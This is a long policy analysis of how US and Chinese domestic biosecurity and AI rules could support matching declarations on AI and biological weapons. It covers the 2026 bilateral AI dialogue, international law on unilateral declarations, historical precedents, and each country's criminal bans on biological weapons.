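# US and Chinese domestic rules on AI and biosecurity as a basis for matching commitments

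## The two sets of rules and the talks they could serve

The United States and China are both parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Each also has its own rules on dangerous pathogens, laboratory research and exports, and each has begun to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), though these are sparser. Because these domestic rules already exist, the two governments could make a commitment on AI and biological weapons without negotiating a treaty. They could issue matching declarations, in which each government makes a statement about its own conduct, in the same or equivalent words, and bases it on its own law.

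The United States and China could probably both say truthfully that their law already forbids anyone to make a biological weapon with the help of AI, because a ban on making such weapons applies whatever tools the maker uses. A claim that their law already requires AI companies to keep their models from helping would rest on much newer rules, some of which are not binding, and one government might be able to make it truthfully while the other could not. Much of the work of drafting matching commitments is distinguishing between these two kinds of claim.

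A government's promise to keep applying its own law can be useful, even though it appears to add nothing. Governments drop domestic rules, often without anyone abroad noticing, and a government that has cited a rule to a rival suffers some diplomatic damage if it later drops that rule. Drafting a declaration also forces each side to check what its law requires, which is not always obvious. But if a rule is weak, a declaration can make a recommendation look like a prohibition, and the other side may then rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

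### Two kinds of commitment

A government can promise not to run a biological weapons programme, and it can promise to stop private actors (companies, scientists, criminals, terrorist groups) from misusing biology or AI. These promises require different evidence, but people confuse them because governments express both in speeches as "we oppose biological weapons".

A state's promise about its own biological programme is hard to check because it concerns military and intelligence facilities that outsiders rarely see, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectorate to visit them. Domestic law helps little, since the government that would be breaking the promise also employs the prosecutors. A promise about private misuse is easier to check, at least in part, because regulations are public, outsiders can find out whether a licensing office exists, and courts sometimes publish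 convictions. When such a promise fails, the usual cause is weak enforcement or a gap in coverage rather than bad faith.

Most domestic rules concern private misuse. They specify which pathogens a laboratory must register, or when an exporter needs a licence. Government laboratories often have to follow them too, but an outsider can learn very little from a state institute's biosafety rules about what the country's armed forces intend. A drafter who starts from domestic rules will therefore naturally write a declaration about private misuse. A pledge that "neither country will develop biological weapons with AI" concerns the conduct of states, and it rests mainly on the Biological Weapons Convention.

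### What counts as law on each side

"Domestic rule" is a loose term for any instrument a government applies at home, from a statute to a technical framework. Some are binding, meaning that someone can enforce them by imposing a penalty, refusing a licence or withdrawing funds. Recommendations are not binding, even when a senior body issues them. The table lists the ranks of instrument that matter for biosecurity and AI.

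| Instrument | Who issues it | What a breach can bring | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Fines or prison, where the statute provides them | Congress |
| Regulation | A federal agency, under a statute | Fines, loss of a licence or registration, sometimes prosecution | The agency, usually after public notice and comment |
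| Executive order | The President | Direct effect mainly on federal agencies | The President or any successor |
| Agency policy | A federal agency | Nothing by itself | The agency |
| Grant condition | The agency that pays for the research | Loss of funds | The funding agency |
| State law | A state legislature | State penalties | The state; Congress can override it |
| **China** | | | |
| Law | The National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | Administrative penalties; prosecution under the Criminal Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee |
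| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Fines, confiscation, loss of a licence | The State Council |
| Ministry rule | One or more ministries or commissions | Warnings and limited fines, unless a higher law allows more | The issuing ministries |
| National standard | National standards authorities | Penalties if the standard is mandatory; usually none if it is recommended | The standards authorities |
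| Technical framework | An expert or standards body | Nothing | The issuing body |

The US and Chinese hierarchies of rules do not match level by level, and translation hides some of the differences. An American "regulation" comes from a single agency, while a Chinese "regulation", if the translator is careful, comes from the State Council and outranks any ministry rule. The Chinese titles are a better guide. Ministries may not call their rules *tiaoli*, so a national text with that title normally comes from the State Council, whereas a *banfa* ("measures") often comes from a ministry. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, for example, are a ministry rule issued jointly by seven agencies. For national standards, the code "GB" marks a mandatory standard and "GB/T" a recommended one, which companies may ignore unless a law, a rule or a contract makes it compulsory.

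The American rules have different weak points. An executive order can direct every federal agency at once, but a president can revoke it just as quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI on the day he took office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Grant conditions have real force over universities that depend on federal money but none over companies that take no such money. California can bind the AI developers within its reach, but the federal government did not write California's law and does not control whether it survives, so a president who cited it to Beijing would be offering a commitment made by the state rather than by the federal government.

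China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document on AI risks (version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025), ranks lowest in legal force among the Chinese instruments. It may well show where Chinese regulators are heading, but China could not cite it as a requirement of Chinese law.

Legal rank is only part of a comparison, because a statute with a narrow definition may reach less conduct than a grant condition with a broad one. The four-question test asks whom each rule binds, what conduct it covers, what happens on breach, and what an outsider can see. Two rules are close enough to support the same sentence in a pair of matching commitments only if the answers are similar for both rules. The last question is the easiest to forget, and it matters most to the other government, which has to judge from abroad whether anyone applies the rule.

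### One Chinese law and a scatter of American measures

China has a single statute, the Biosecurity Law, that covers most of the field. The NPC Standing Committee adopted it on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. The committee amended it on 26 April 2024, effective the same day. These dates come from the page *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a site that tracks the Chinese legislature. The page lists an English translation of the 2020 version but has the current text only in Chinese.

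China's Biosecurity Law has ten chapters. Chapter 1 sets out general principles, and Chapter 2 sets up the system for managing risk, including monitoring, lists and emergency response. Chapter 3 covers outbreaks of human, animal and plant disease. Chapter 4 covers the safety of biotechnology research and its applications, and Chapter 5 covers laboratories that handle pathogens. Chapter 6 protects human genetic resources and other biological resources, which is more relevant to foreign access to Chinese samples and data than to weapons. Chapter 7 covers bioterrorism and biological weapons. Chapter 8 deals with building national capacity, Chapter 9 with legal liability, and Chapter 10 with definitions and other closing matters. No chapter is devoted to AI models or to orders for synthetic DNA. Export controls rest mainly on a separate Export Control Law, which the Standing Committee passed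 on the same day in October 2020.

The United States has no such code, and its equivalents are spread across separate rules. A federal criminal statute covers weapons, the subject of Chapter 7. Laboratories, the subject of Chapter 5, fall under the select agent regulations, which restrict who may possess or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, and under biosafety guidelines that the National Institutes of Health attaches to its funding. The closest equivalent to Chapter 4 is a mix of funding policies and a May 2025 executive order on "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties of a kind the government considers too risky. The order also told officials to revise or replace a 2024 federal framework on DNA orders, which worked through research funding. The Commerce Department runs most of the relevant export controls under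 another statute, and some of the binding law on AI comes from the states.

China's Biosecurity Law is easier to cite in a declaration because it is a single statute, but that does not make it stronger. Much of it states duties in general terms and leaves the detail to regulations, ministry rules and lists. The American measures are scattered, but some are very specific. A drafter has to check the specific provisions on both sides before writing "both countries require".

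### Where made-to-order DNA and AI models come in

Older biosecurity rules treat a dangerous pathogen as a physical sample, which its holder must register and needs permission to transfer. With synthetic DNA, a customer can instead send a company a genetic sequence in a computer file, and the company builds the corresponding molecule and ships it. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook University in New York reported that they had produced poliovirus starting from synthetic DNA, and the price of made-to-order DNA has fallen sharply since then. Rules about who may keep a sample do not obviously cover someone who orders genetic material. Synthesis screening is meant to close this gap by having the supplier check both the order and the customer before shipping.

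A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can explain technical material and help a user work through problems. The worry is that it could give expertise to someone who lacks it. AI tools built for biology learn from protein or genetic data and propose new biological designs, and are probably most useful to people who already have training. With either kind of model, someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials, find equipment and do the laboratory work, and an older rule may apply at each of those steps. A declaration on AI and biological weapons therefore depends heavily on laboratory, synthesis and export rules that were mostly written without AI in mind.

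### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing already have a setting where they could exchange such declarations. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed in The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC a few days earlier that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Domestic rules can support this kind of commitment because it concerns private misuse. The Chinese statement, carried in People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), was about AI development and governance in general.

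The plan became more concrete on September 20, when Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry counts that month's trade round, held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the round. Neither man runs a ministry that regulates laboratories or pathogens, so talks on a biosecurity declaration would need to include other officials.

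Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. Both described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they used different names for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". Asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This difference could make it harder to write a pair of declarations with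 identical wording.

Biology has come up mostly on the American side. Bessent said that future discussions could address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke more broadly, saying that the two leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). A declaration about private misuse of biology would fit under either remark, but Bessent was describing only a possible topic, and Wang did not mention biology.

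By mid-November the incident channel was still not operating. VOA (2026), relaying a Reuters report, said that contact ran largely through senior officials directly and that further talks were planned on managing misuse of the technology. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. If he is right, even this modest crisis channel depends on what each country's own rules require companies to disclose.

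Bessent added a second possible subject on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards described an understanding on human control of military AI. Apart from that, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a pledge of more AI cooperation, but that the meeting brought no major breakthrough.

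The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) expected that meeting to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027.

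## Choosing between parallel declarations, a joint statement and a treaty

Before US and Chinese officials draft anything about biology, they have to decide what kind of document to write. They could issue parallel declarations, which are separate texts that match only if their content is equivalent. They could agree on a single text and publish it as a joint statement. Or they could conclude a treaty, a single agreed text that the parties intend to be binding under international law.

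| | Parallel declarations | Joint statement | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the governments must do | Each approves its own text, usually after showing the other a draft | Agree on every word, in English and Chinese | Agree on every word, sign, and obtain approval at home |
| Usual time | Days to months | Weeks to months, often with a summit as the deadline | Years |
| Legal effect | Usually none | Usually none | Binding on the parties |
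| How a state leaves | It announces a new policy, or just stops | The same | It gives notice under the withdrawal clause |

Domestic approval is the slow part of a treaty. In the United States, it normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, although presidents also conclude many binding "executive agreements" without a Senate vote. In China, the NPC Standing Committee ratifies important treaties. Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, the BWC opened for signature in April 1972, and the United States ratified it in 1975. A party that wants to leave the BWC must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

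Whether a document is a joint statement or a treaty depends on what the parties intended, not on its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Gulf foreign ministers as a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. This is why US government lawyers avoid "shall" and "agree" in non-binding political texts and prefer "intend". Since 2023 the State Department has had to report the more significant of these texts to Congress.

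### When a declaration binds the state that makes it

A government can bind itself in international law just by making a public statement. The leading authority is the ICJ's two *Nuclear Tests* judgments of 20 December 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued France the year before to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president, foreign minister and defence minister all said publicly that the 1974 round of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France to stop. Since that gave Australia and New Zealand what they wanted, the Court found that there was nothing left to decide.

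The judges inferred France's intention from its words and the circumstances. French leaders had spoken publicly and to the whole world, and other states were entitled to rely on what they said. It made no difference that France had received nothing in return or that no other state had formally accepted the promise. But the judges also said that a court should read a state's words narrowly when they limit its own freedom of action. In 1995, after France announced a new series of underground tests, New Zealand asked the ICJ to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

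The 1986 ruling on the border between Burkina Faso and Mali is closer to the US-Chinese situation. Mali's president had told a journalist in 1975 that his government would comply with whatever an African mediation commission decided about the border, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. An ICJ chamber held that this remark did not bind Mali. France had been addressing the whole world, and a declaration was the only practical way to make a promise to everyone, whereas Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement if they had wanted legal obligations. The United States and China could also sign one, so a court would probably hesitate to find a binding promise in declarations that they had deliberately kept separate.

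In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the law on unilateral declarations in ten Guiding Principles. A declaration creates an obligation only if the state makes it publicly, shows that it means to be bound, and uses clear and specific terms. Any doubt counts against an obligation. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always commit their states, and other officials can do so within their own fields if authorized. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any exit terms in the declaration, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

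Most political declarations create no legal obligation, because the government never meant to be bound or because the wording is too vague to show what it must do. "We oppose the misuse of AI" fails on both grounds. A declaration that only restates domestic law has a further weakness, which is that it doesn't promise to keep that law. A government that declares "Our law prohibits the production of biological weapons" has not broken its word if the legislature later repeals the law. Even a political commitment needs a verb about the future, such as "will continue to prohibit". If the governments want no legal obligation, they should say so in the text, since leaving the question open invites the sort of argument that France lost.

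### What earlier declarations achieved

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its biological research to defence. He added toxins in February 1970. He did not ask any other country to act first. The domestic measure was a presidential directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, and the armed forces destroyed the stockpile over the next few years. The Central Intelligence Agency nevertheless kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, as a Senate committee revealed in 1975. The Soviet Union issued no matching renunciation. It joined the BWC instead and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Nixon's decision probably made the treaty easier to conclude, but the episode also suggests that a treaty is not always safer than a unilateral declaration,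 since the United States largely kept a promise it could have withdrawn at any time while the Soviet Union broke a binding treaty that had no inspectors to detect violations.

The nuclear initiatives of 1991 are the best example of rapid matching. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar but not identical steps for the Soviet Union, which Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended for Russia in January 1992. Both sides carried out their steps through military orders, without new statutes. The US government later reported that it had cut its stock of non-strategic nuclear weapons by about 90% between 1991 and 2009. Russia also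 made large cuts, but American officials have long said that it did not finish them, particularly for its ground forces. Neither side had promised inspections or figures, so outsiders cannot determine whether Russia finished.

On 12 November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping issued a joint announcement on climate change in which each country stated its own target. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China intended to reach peak carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20% of its primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. The governments presented these quite different commitments as equivalent.

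Each country's progress then depended on its domestic measures. Obama relied heavily on the Clean Power Plan, a regulation to cut emissions from power stations. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before it had taken effect, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. US emissions in 2024 were roughly a fifth below the 2005 level, which left the target out of reach. China wrote its energy goals into its five-year plans, and official figures put the non-fossil share close to 20% by 2024. China kept its target after the US policy collapsed, presumably because it wanted cleaner air and a solar industry for its own reasons.

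A 2015 understanding on hacking is the nearest precedent in form. During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the White House and the Chinese government published separate lists of results. Both lists included the same commitment that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Both countries already had criminal laws against stealing trade secrets, but those laws were little use against a government's own hackers, a problem with any promise about state conduct. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 US officials were saying publicly that China had broken the commitment, which China denied. The agreed wording gave US officials a specific sentence to cite, though it did not prevent the breach, if there was one.

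China has also declined to match a unilateral American pledge on anti-satellite tests. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier, a Russian test had left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. The American pledge was executive policy and was not based on a statute. More than 30 other governments had made the same pledge by the end of 2023, but China had not. In December 2022 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that called on all states to join and passed by 155 votes to 9. Chinese diplomats objected that the pledge didn't cover other anti-satellite weapons, and that the United States had already carried out the kind of test it was now giving up. They preferred the space weapons treaty that China and Russia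 had been proposing since 2008.

These cases are few and varied, but they suggest that a government matches a declaration when it already has its own reason to do what is declared. Gorbachev, like Bush, wanted scattered warheads under firmer control after the attempted coup of August 1991. China saw no benefit to itself in the satellite pledge. Declarations about existing biosecurity law should be easier to match, since each government has already decided to have the law. They are also easy to make, which limits how much they should reassure the other side.

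### Two statements on human control

Washington and Beijing have twice made announcements about keeping humans in charge of AI. When Xi met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said both leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The official Chinese account of the meeting carried the same commitment. The commitment leaves out a lot, such as whether AI may advise the person who decides, but it identifies one decision and who must keep control of it.

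The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026 differ much more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. In the same sentence, which AsiaOne carried in full, he added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A little later he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". The first description would cover an AI system that picks targets for a single drone, but the other two might not.

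Xinhua's version, as relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), had no military content. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was Xi's proposal, and Xinhua did not describe it as agreed by the two men. Xi had already called for humans to keep control of AI when he met Trump at the White House on 24 September, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. Beijing may simply have repeated its usual position in November while Bessent described a separate exchange.

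Translation is a smaller problem, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Global Times wrote of "safety risks", whereas Rediff (2026), quoting the same Xinhua account, had "security risks". In English, biosafety usually means preventing accidents and biosecurity means preventing theft and misuse, but Chinese uses *shengwu anquan* for both. Two declarations on *shengwu anquan* that look identical in Chinese could therefore commit the governments to different things in English.

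There seems to be no official American text that would settle what Washington thinks it agreed to. Just after the meeting, The Straits Times noted that the United States had yet to publish its own account of the talks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the following week that the agreement had not appeared in any written statement. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

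On the same day, the same leaders agreed on a joint text with Vladimir Putin, a four-point declaration published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It did not mention AI. All three governments published it, in versions that differed mainly in the order of the names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The sentence on nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and a US–Soviet statement of 1985. Wording that has been in use for forty years is probably easier to agree on than new wording about a technology the two sides don't call by the same name.

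The military AI understanding has no common text. If an American official later accused China of breaking it, the official could quote only Bessent's interview, and Beijing could answer that it never agreed to anything about military decisions. The lack of a text also leaves the two armed forces with nothing to turn into orders. Neither account of the understanding clearly defines which decisions must stay in human hands. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without such a definition, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

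An older dispute between the two countries shows how such a gap can lead to accusations of bad faith. At a press conference in Washington in September 2015, Xi said that China had no intention to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. When China later put weapons there, American officials said he had broken his word. Chinese officials replied that necessary defensive facilities did not amount to militarisation. No agreed text defined the term, so the remark damaged trust. "Misuse", "dangerous research" and "prevent access" could cause similar disputes in a declaration on biology if left undefined.

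### Which form suits AI and biology

Unlike a declaration, a treaty could oblige both countries to pass particular laws, set up inspections or regular reporting, and require notice before either party left. A president can still withdraw from a treaty, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but has to do so openly. If the aim were to limit what the two governments themselves do with AI and pathogens, a treaty would be worth years of negotiation, because promises about secret programmes are worth little without verification. A treaty is very unlikely at present, however. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. A treaty that defined which AI models it covered might also be out of date before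 the Senate voted on it.

In a joint statement, both governments endorse the same wording, so there is no room for two accounts, and either can quote it back to the other. But they have to agree on every term, including what to call AI, and negotiators short of time tend to settle such disagreements by choosing a vaguer word. A joint sentence about domestic law also has to be true in both legal systems, and the easiest way to achieve that is to make it very general.

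Some specialists think it is too early for the two governments to draft commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the AI dialogue should be a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining or negotiated outcome. The experts would compare how they test models before release for a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons, and what they do to reduce those dangers. They think trust is too low for more, and that a negotiation would bring in export controls and access to American models, on which neither side will move. They also point to the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where the US sent technical experts, China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics.

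Others want the talks to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, favours agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, a China technology consultant, has proposed that the governments define red lines in several areas, including biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for the next phase. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" discussions and actions, in which neither side makes its safety measures conditional on the other's.

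Their argument is persuasive against bargaining but weaker against matching declarations. They themselves offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model. On their reading, each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. A declaration that restates existing biosecurity law fits that description well, because neither side gives anything up. A purely technical exchange cannot produce a public statement that a third country, a legislator or a later administration can use to judge a government's conduct. But experts who meet regularly would learn how the other country's rules work in practice, which would make a declaration more accurate. The technical exchange and the declaration could go ahead together.

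For a commitment built on domestic rules, parallel declarations seem the best choice. Each government can name its own statutes in its own legal vocabulary, and neither needs a legislature's consent. A government with a stronger rule can describe it accurately instead of diluting it to fit shared wording. This approach obviously risks a repeat of Shenzhen, but the 2015 hacking commitment shows how to reduce that risk. Officials should compare both texts in both languages beforehand, and each government should publish its own on the same day. If the wording converged, they could later issue a joint statement with little extra work.

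### The four-question test

Once they have chosen a form, the drafters can apply the four-question test to the rules behind each sentence:

1. Whom does the rule bind? It may apply to everyone in the country, to licence holders, or only to institutions that take public money.
2. What conduct does it cover? Definitions and lists usually answer this better than the title or the opening article.
3. What happens on breach? For a rule that isn't binding, the answer is "nothing".
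4. What can an outsider see? This could be the text of the rule, the name of the agency that applies it, or published cases and penalties.

The two countries' answers don't have to be identical. If one country fines violators and the other revokes their licences, the text can still say "each government penalises". But if the answers to any question differ so much that the wording would mislead readers about one country, the drafter has to narrow it or drop it.

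The sentence "Both countries require oversight of high-risk pathogen research" would mislead readers, who would assume that the American rule covers privately funded research too. American oversight has worked mainly through conditions on federal funding, so a company that pays for its own experiments may fall outside it. China's Biosecurity Law applies to biotechnology research in the country whoever pays for it. "Each government requires oversight of the high-risk pathogen research that it funds" removes that mismatch. The drafter would still have to check whether "high-risk" covers the same experiments in both countries, what a laboratory loses if it ignores the rule, and whether anyone abroad could detect a violation.

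## How each country bans biological weapons at home and reports on it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the firmest basis the two governments share for matching commitments. China joined in 1984, according to *China Biological Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington. Article I bans biological weapons, and Article IV requires each party to put that ban into its domestic law.

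### The treaty's ban and the duty to legislate

In Article I, each party promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify their type and quantity. It makes the same promise about weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes. The treaty lists no forbidden pathogens and sets no maximum quantities. Whether an agent is lawful depends on its purpose, so a flask of anthrax bacteria can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a munitions plant. This keeps the ban from going out of date as biology changes, but it also makes violations hard to prove, because intent is harder to establish than quantity.

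Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the same acts on its territory and anywhere else under its control. It leaves the choice of measures to each state's constitutional processes. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, argue that a prohibition on paper is not enough, and that parties must also adopt controls that work, including on synthetic DNA. Many governments would accept the general point but not that particular conclusion, since the treaty names no specific control. (Article III, on transfers to others, matters mainly for export controls.)

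### The American criminal ban

The United States ratified the BWC in 1975, but its implementing law, the U.S. Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, became law only in May 1990. The act's stated purposes are to implement the BWC and to protect the country against biological terrorism. The main offence is in section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code. That section, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), applies to anyone who "knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains, or possesses" a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The maximum sentence is life in prison. Attempts, threats and conspiracies carry the same penalty, as does knowingly helping a foreign state or any organisation to commit the offence.

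Congress added a lesser offence, section 175(b), in 2001. A person who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person planned an attack. Both offences use the treaty's test of purpose, but American law also lists "bona fide research" among the legitimate purposes, which the BWC does not. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2004 that these purposes are exempt from the section's general prohibitions.

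Several neighbouring sections are narrower. Section 175b restricts who may possess or receive select agents. Section 175c bans almost all private work with the smallpox virus and its close derivatives, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, according to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Using a biological weapon falls under section 2332a, which allows the death penalty if someone dies.

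The narrower sections can have gaps that the general ban does not. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin without registration, because section 175b referred to two sections of the select agent regulations and the regulators had listed ricin in a third. The mistake dated from 2004, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed it before then. Congress corrected the reference in July 2019. The general ban in section 175 does not depend on the list, so it covered ricin throughout.

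### The Chinese ban

Chapter 7 of China's Biosecurity Law has five articles. Article 61 prohibits anyone from developing, making, otherwise acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons. It also prohibits inciting, funding or helping others to obtain them. Article 62 requires government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could serve bioterrorism or weapons production, and Article 63 requires civilian departments and military bodies to monitor them. Article 64 covers treatment and decontamination after an attack. Article 65 provides for finding and disposing of biological weapons left over from war, a reference to Japan's attacks on China between 1937 and 1945.

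The law's closing chapter defines a biological weapon in almost the same words as Article I of the BWC. It covers agents and toxins, however they originate or are produced, if their type and quantity go beyond what peaceful purposes require. The Chinese and American bans use essentially the same test because their drafters copied it from the same treaty.

Chapter 7 sets no penalties. Under Chapter 9, violations that amount to crimes lead to criminal liability, so prosecutors must rely on the Criminal Law. That law has no offence called "making a biological weapon", but since an amendment of December 2001 it has covered such conduct through general offences involving toxic substances and the pathogens of infectious diseases. Under Article 125, a person who illegally makes, trades, transports or stores these materials in a way that endangers public safety faces three to ten years in prison.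 In serious cases the penalty is ten years to life, or death. Articles 114 and 115 set a similar range of penalties for releasing them.

The American definition of a biological agent expressly includes organisms that harm animals or plants, but a weapon against crops would not clearly fall under Chinese offences about infectious disease and public safety. Article 125 also omits the word "develop". Chinese criminal law generally punishes preparation for a crime, so prosecutors could probably charge someone for early work on a weapon, but they would need an extra legal step that section 175 makes unnecessary.

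### The Resolution 1540 matrices

Drafters can start this comparison from existing UN records. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004, requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A Council committee keeps a matrix for each country that lists activities, such as manufacture or transfer, and shows whether a law prohibits each one, whether violators face penalties, and which document contains each rule. China's published matrix cites the Criminal Law as the source of penalties for manufacture.

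The matrices are useful as an index, and both governments already accept the format. But the committee's experts compile them largely from what governments report, and an X in a box shows only that a provision exists, not that anyone has enforced it. A matrix from before October 2020 also cannot include China's Biosecurity Law. A drafter should take the rows from the matrix and fill in the current law, as the following table does for biological weapons.

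| Activity | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Section 175: up to life | Biosecurity Law, Article 61; penalty depends on the rules on manufacture or preparation |
| Make | Section 175: up to life | Article 61; Criminal Law, Article 125: 3–10 years, or from 10 years to death if serious |
| Acquire or possess | Section 175: up to life for a weapon; up to 10 years without a peaceful justification | Article 61; Article 125 covers trading and storing |
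| Transfer | Section 175: up to life | Article 125 covers trading and transporting |
| Use | Section 2332a: up to life, or death if someone dies | Article 61; Criminal Law, Articles 114–115: 3–10 years, or from 10 years to death if serious harm results |
| Help others | Section 175 for foreign states and organisations; general law on accomplices for the rest | Article 61; general law on accomplices, and separate offences of financing terrorism |

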